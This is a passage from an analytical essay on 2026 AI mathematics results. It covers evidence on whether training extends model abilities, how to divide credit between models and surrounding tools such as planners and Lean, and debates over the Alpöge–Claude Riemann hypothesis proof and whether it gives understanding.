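Several of these results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Du and colleagues used school mathematics, which is common in training text, whereas Wang and colleagues invented their algebra to avoid familiar problems. A model could easily have a hidden ability in school mathematics but not in the invented algebra. Wang's and Zhai's models, and most of Cai's, had also been through later rounds of training before the experiments began, so the results show what further training adds to such models rather than to a base model.

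Cai and colleagues' detailed results contain evidence for both sides of the disagreement about ordinary reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, it raised Qwen3-8B's score at 256 attempts from 23.3% to 36.7% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 53.3% to 36.7%. The average change is only −0.5 points because large gains and losses nearly cancel out, so neither the claim that training extends a model's abilities nor the claim that it narrows them holds for every model.

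Results on learning from examples also conflict. Yue and colleagues found that it could extend a model's abilities, but when Zhai and colleagues trained a model to imitate correct searches, it solved only 73 of the two-search questions, four fewer than the original model. It also tried far fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per question in 64 attempts, compared with about 40 before training. Zhai and colleagues had built the example searches from the answer key rather than taking them from a stronger model's reasoning, so the choice of examples may matter more than whether a model learns by imitation.

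### How far the results extend

Apart from Yue and colleagues' work, the largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters and most had 12 billion or fewer, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3. Training was also often short. Wang and colleagues used 100 training steps and Zhai and colleagues used 200 problems, whereas R1-Zero's training included more than five million attempts. Du and colleagues found that mathematical performance improved more slowly than formatting, so short experiments may underestimate what long training adds.

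Counting attempts is also impractical for something as long as the Riemann proof, because even a very reliable model would almost never write the whole proof correctly without checking it. Claude could use a proof checker and correct its mistakes, so a fair comparison would give its base model the same tools and the same guidance from Alpöge. Outside researchers can't make that comparison because Anthropic hasn't released the base model.

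## Whether the competence belongs to the model or to the system around it

Claude had a proof checker and an expert's guidance when it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many of the most impressive results of 2026 came from models with similar help, and researchers disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models succeed partly because ordinary software often guides and checks them. Mitchell made the same point. Coding agents work this way, and so does AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that relies on Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI points to a result that he says needed no such software.

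### A result without a proof checker

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and how fast this maximum grows as the number of points increases. The corners of a square with one-unit sides form four such pairs, while the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a one-unit side form five, the most possible with four points. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. As the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the conjecture stood for 80 years until OpenAI's model disproved it in May 2026.

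Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the model had used anything beyond its own chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean. He answered that it reasons like a human, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." If he is right, no proof checker rejected bad steps while the model worked, so the model had to avoid or detect its mistakes by itself. That would be evidence against the view that the competence belongs mainly to the surrounding software.

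Verifiers probably scored many of the model's attempts during training, but the result is still the model's own, just as a student's exam answers are their own even though a teacher marked their homework. People also had to confirm the proof afterwards, which matters to Kambhampati because he thinks reasoning includes being able to establish that a hunch is correct. But finding a proof is a different task from confirming it, and the model seems to have found this one alone.

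Outsiders have to take Bubeck's word for this, since OpenAI has not published the raw chain of thought. They also don't know how many other open problems the model tried and failed to solve. A high failure rate would be a good reason to distrust the model's next proof, but the model would still have produced this one itself.

### The same model with and without a planner

Researchers can measure what the software around a model contributes by giving the model the same tasks with and without it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for planning. In its system, the model reads a task in English and writes the formal files that a conventional planner needs. The planner searches for a plan, a validator reports errors, and the model has up to four rounds to repair the files. The model then translates the plan back into English.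 Without the system, the model has to produce a plan from the English description by itself.

The table gives the average share of tasks solved over three runs of 50 problems each.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move crates between depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Deliver packages | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
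| Blocksworld with disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Deliver packages, with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Find a time for a meeting | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Plan a day of meetings across a city | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Plan a trip with direct flights | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On the first four tasks, the planner raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5% but left Gemini's at about 98%. It made little difference to either model on the three scheduling tasks. GPT-5.4's very low score on the trip task may be partly due to the answer key, which counts a travel day as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure.

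Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answers were right. When it judged GPT-5.4's answers three times, the success rate on a task varied by as much as 12 percentage points. The small differences in the table are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, but a gain of 70 points is far too large to be a judging error.

GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner are still puzzling, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on the same four planning tasks. Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-5.4 writes, and it may have written little or none in this test. If so, some of the 70-point gain came from the planner making up for the missing reasoning, and a fairer comparison would let the model reason at length before answering.

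A planner can also make results worse. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-5 improved slightly, from 34% to 40%. The losses probably occur because the planner solves whatever problem the files describe, so a mistake in the description can make a model fail a puzzle it could have solved alone.

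When a task needs both the model and the planner, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Removing each part in turn and measuring how far the score falls does not give shares that add up to the total. On the first four tasks, the model alone scores 28%, the planner alone scores zero because it can't parse English, and the two together score 97.5%. Removing the planner therefore lowers the score by 69.5 points, and removing the model lowers it by 97.5. These drops add up to 167 points, far more than the combined score.

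We can still say which part does which job. GPT-5.4 works out what the problem is and states it exactly, and the planner finds the plan. Gemini can do both jobs. The two combined systems score almost the same, so we can't tell from their scores whether the model inside can plan.

Newer models also depend on tools for some very long procedures, such as the task with 255 levels of reasoning. But proving a famous conjecture also requires finding an approach that nobody has thought of.

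### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove this and failed. The model did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Scientific American wrote at the time that the problem itself was "no closer to being solved".

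Alpöge's later work with Claude builds on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have in certain finite number systems. Much simplified, the idea is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution several times over. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3 twice, or with multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity m or more at each of N solutions, then

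N × m ≤ d

If a polynomial of degree 100 has a zero of multiplicity 5 at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions, and a higher multiplicity would lower that limit.

Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method is hard to apply to ordinary primes. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a much simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. They imitated multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Maier calls the chain the decisive idea and reports that Alpöge credits it to Claude.

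*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The later parts of the argument use mathematics in which Alpöge is not an expert, and he admits that he hasn't mastered much of it. But he also guided the work repeatedly, and his timeline of it runs from 6 October to 16 November. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted this expert guidance with OpenAI's release in October of more than 370 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

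Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis without Alpöge, who had not proved it alone either, so the result seems to have depended on both. This comparison is much rougher than the one with the planner, because the model may have improved between August and November, and Alpöge took ideas from mathematics that OpenAI had published in the meantime. Nobody has reported giving the November model the same problem without an expert.

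Lean's contribution, which is easier to identify, was to make the result trustworthy. A proof checker can reject a bad step, but it doesn't generate ideas such as trying theta lifts, so Lean did not do for Claude what the planner did for GPT-5.4. The archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which rules out redefining a term to make the theorem easy. Two of the programs that checked the proof's logic have mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

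On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version that cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it. The proof may rest on fewer ideas than its original size suggested, though the shorter version isn't necessarily easier for a person to follow.

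### Deep Blue and Move 37

In October 2026, Terence Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI and would require something more than current systems. He thought that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. Tao had also said in March that such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Mathematicians have so far not identified any new kind of mathematics in what Alpöge and Claude produced.

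The neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of possible moves. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof can be seen as searching a vast tree of possible arguments. On this account, Claude succeeded because it could search many areas of mathematics at once.

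To test the idea that proofs found with AI range more widely, Zador sorted the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five were the Riemann proof, three proofs by people, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one by AI. The Riemann proof's steps were spread as widely as if they were divided equally among 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five.

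But the map describes the finished proof, not how Alpöge and Claude found it. A proof that uses 12 fields could come from a wide search or from someone noticing how the fields fit together. Zador also warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software assigned the steps to fields, partly based on file names. A proof of 17 million lines might draw on many fields just because it is so long.

Literal brute force is impossible here. If a proof takes only 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 possible arguments, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any system that finds a long proof has to ignore nearly all the possibilities without examining them. Deep Blue also needed rules for judging positions, but people wrote many of them, whereas Claude learned from its training which steps look promising.

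AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol may therefore be a better comparison. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, referring to a surprising move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that some commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo searched too, but it used neural networks to choose which moves were worth examining. Calling Claude's work a search likewise doesn't explain how it chose what to try. Kambhampati might say that it retrieved patterns from other proofs, while Beckmann and Queloz would ask whether it had grasped a principle, and the proof itself is consistent with either explanation.

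### Whether a proof has to give people insight

The announcement also revived an old argument about what proofs are for. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading expert on computer-checked proofs, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," as McBurnett reports. De Toffoli and Duede think this is a serious defect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

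1. A proof is special because it gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In principle, each of them can go through it and see that it is right.
2. It can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas with one another.
3. Nobody can understand 17 million lines of Lean in this way.
4. The code therefore lacks what mathematicians most want from a proof, even if it is correct.

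The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had expected this problem a year earlier. He said that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and added, "I just don't care that that exists." Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, quotes him but also gives the counterargument. Reading all the code would take more than 13 working years, but people can know that the theorem is true without reading it. They only have to trust the kernel, the fairly simple program that checks each step. They can read the kernel and run it themselves, so they don't have to take Alpöge's word for the result.

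This is a good reply to the first step of the argument, though it replaces trust in people with trust in computers and software. Mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own field, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a proof matters more for establishing a result or for explaining it. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and for those results it doesn't matter whether anyone understands why. But someone who wants to apply the method to a new problem needs to understand the ideas behind it.

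A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the same theorem, which Masullo had written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

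The computer check of Claude's proof covers only the code, so someone will have to check that any written explanation describes the same argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof. Alpöge avoided such a mismatch by releasing no written proof.

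That work has begun. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to produce a 265-page guide. The guide reduces the main inequality in the proof to 13 simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

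### Whether Claude understands what it proved

Whether mathematicians understand the proof is a separate question from whether Claude did. Their current confusion isn't evidence that Claude was confused too, because an argument can be too long for a person to hold in mind but not for a machine. If they fully understand the proof by 2028, that won't show that Claude understood it in 2026. Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. If so, the feeling depends on the thinker's mental capacity as well as the quality of the theory.

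The evidence about Claude is mixed. It suggested a specific and useful length for the chain, which is some evidence that it understood what the chain had to do. Its explanations seem much worse. According to Alpöge, the first theorem in its written version began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Tao has complained more generally that AI dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. Bad explanations don't rule out understanding, but a good explanation usually requires knowing which steps matter.

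A better test would be to ask Claude where the proof would fail for a different function. The Davenport-Heilbronn function has much in common with the zeta function but also has zeros off the critical line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail for it at some step. If Claude could identify that step and the missing property that causes the failure, this would be good evidence that it understands why the theorem is true, which Lean's approval of the original proof doesn't establish.

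The understanding might also belong to the whole system, as the systems reply to Searle held. The planning experiments give a more realistic example than Searle's man in a room. Suppose GPT-5.4 and the planner have worked out a delivery route, and someone asks what would change if a road closed. The model can remove the road from the file, and the planner can find a new route. GPT-5.4 often fails at such tasks alone, and the planner can't read the question. On an ability-based account, the combination understands deliveries better than either part does. It may also satisfy a model-based account, because the file describes how the deliveries work and the planner uses it to find every route.

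Searle would say that the symbols in the file still mean nothing to the system. Someone who accepts that a combination of parts can understand has to look at how those parts work together. Thousands of physicists work on ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's particle accelerator, and none of them needs to understand every component. Together they can explain how the detector works, because each can pass questions on to colleagues and combine the answers.

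Alpöge, Claude and Lean had not reached that point when the proof came out. Lean could confirm that each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas followed from earlier ones, and Alpöge knew where the main idea had come from. But Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Claude might have been able to answer questions about how the parts of the proof fit together, but the proof's correctness doesn't show that Claude had this ability.
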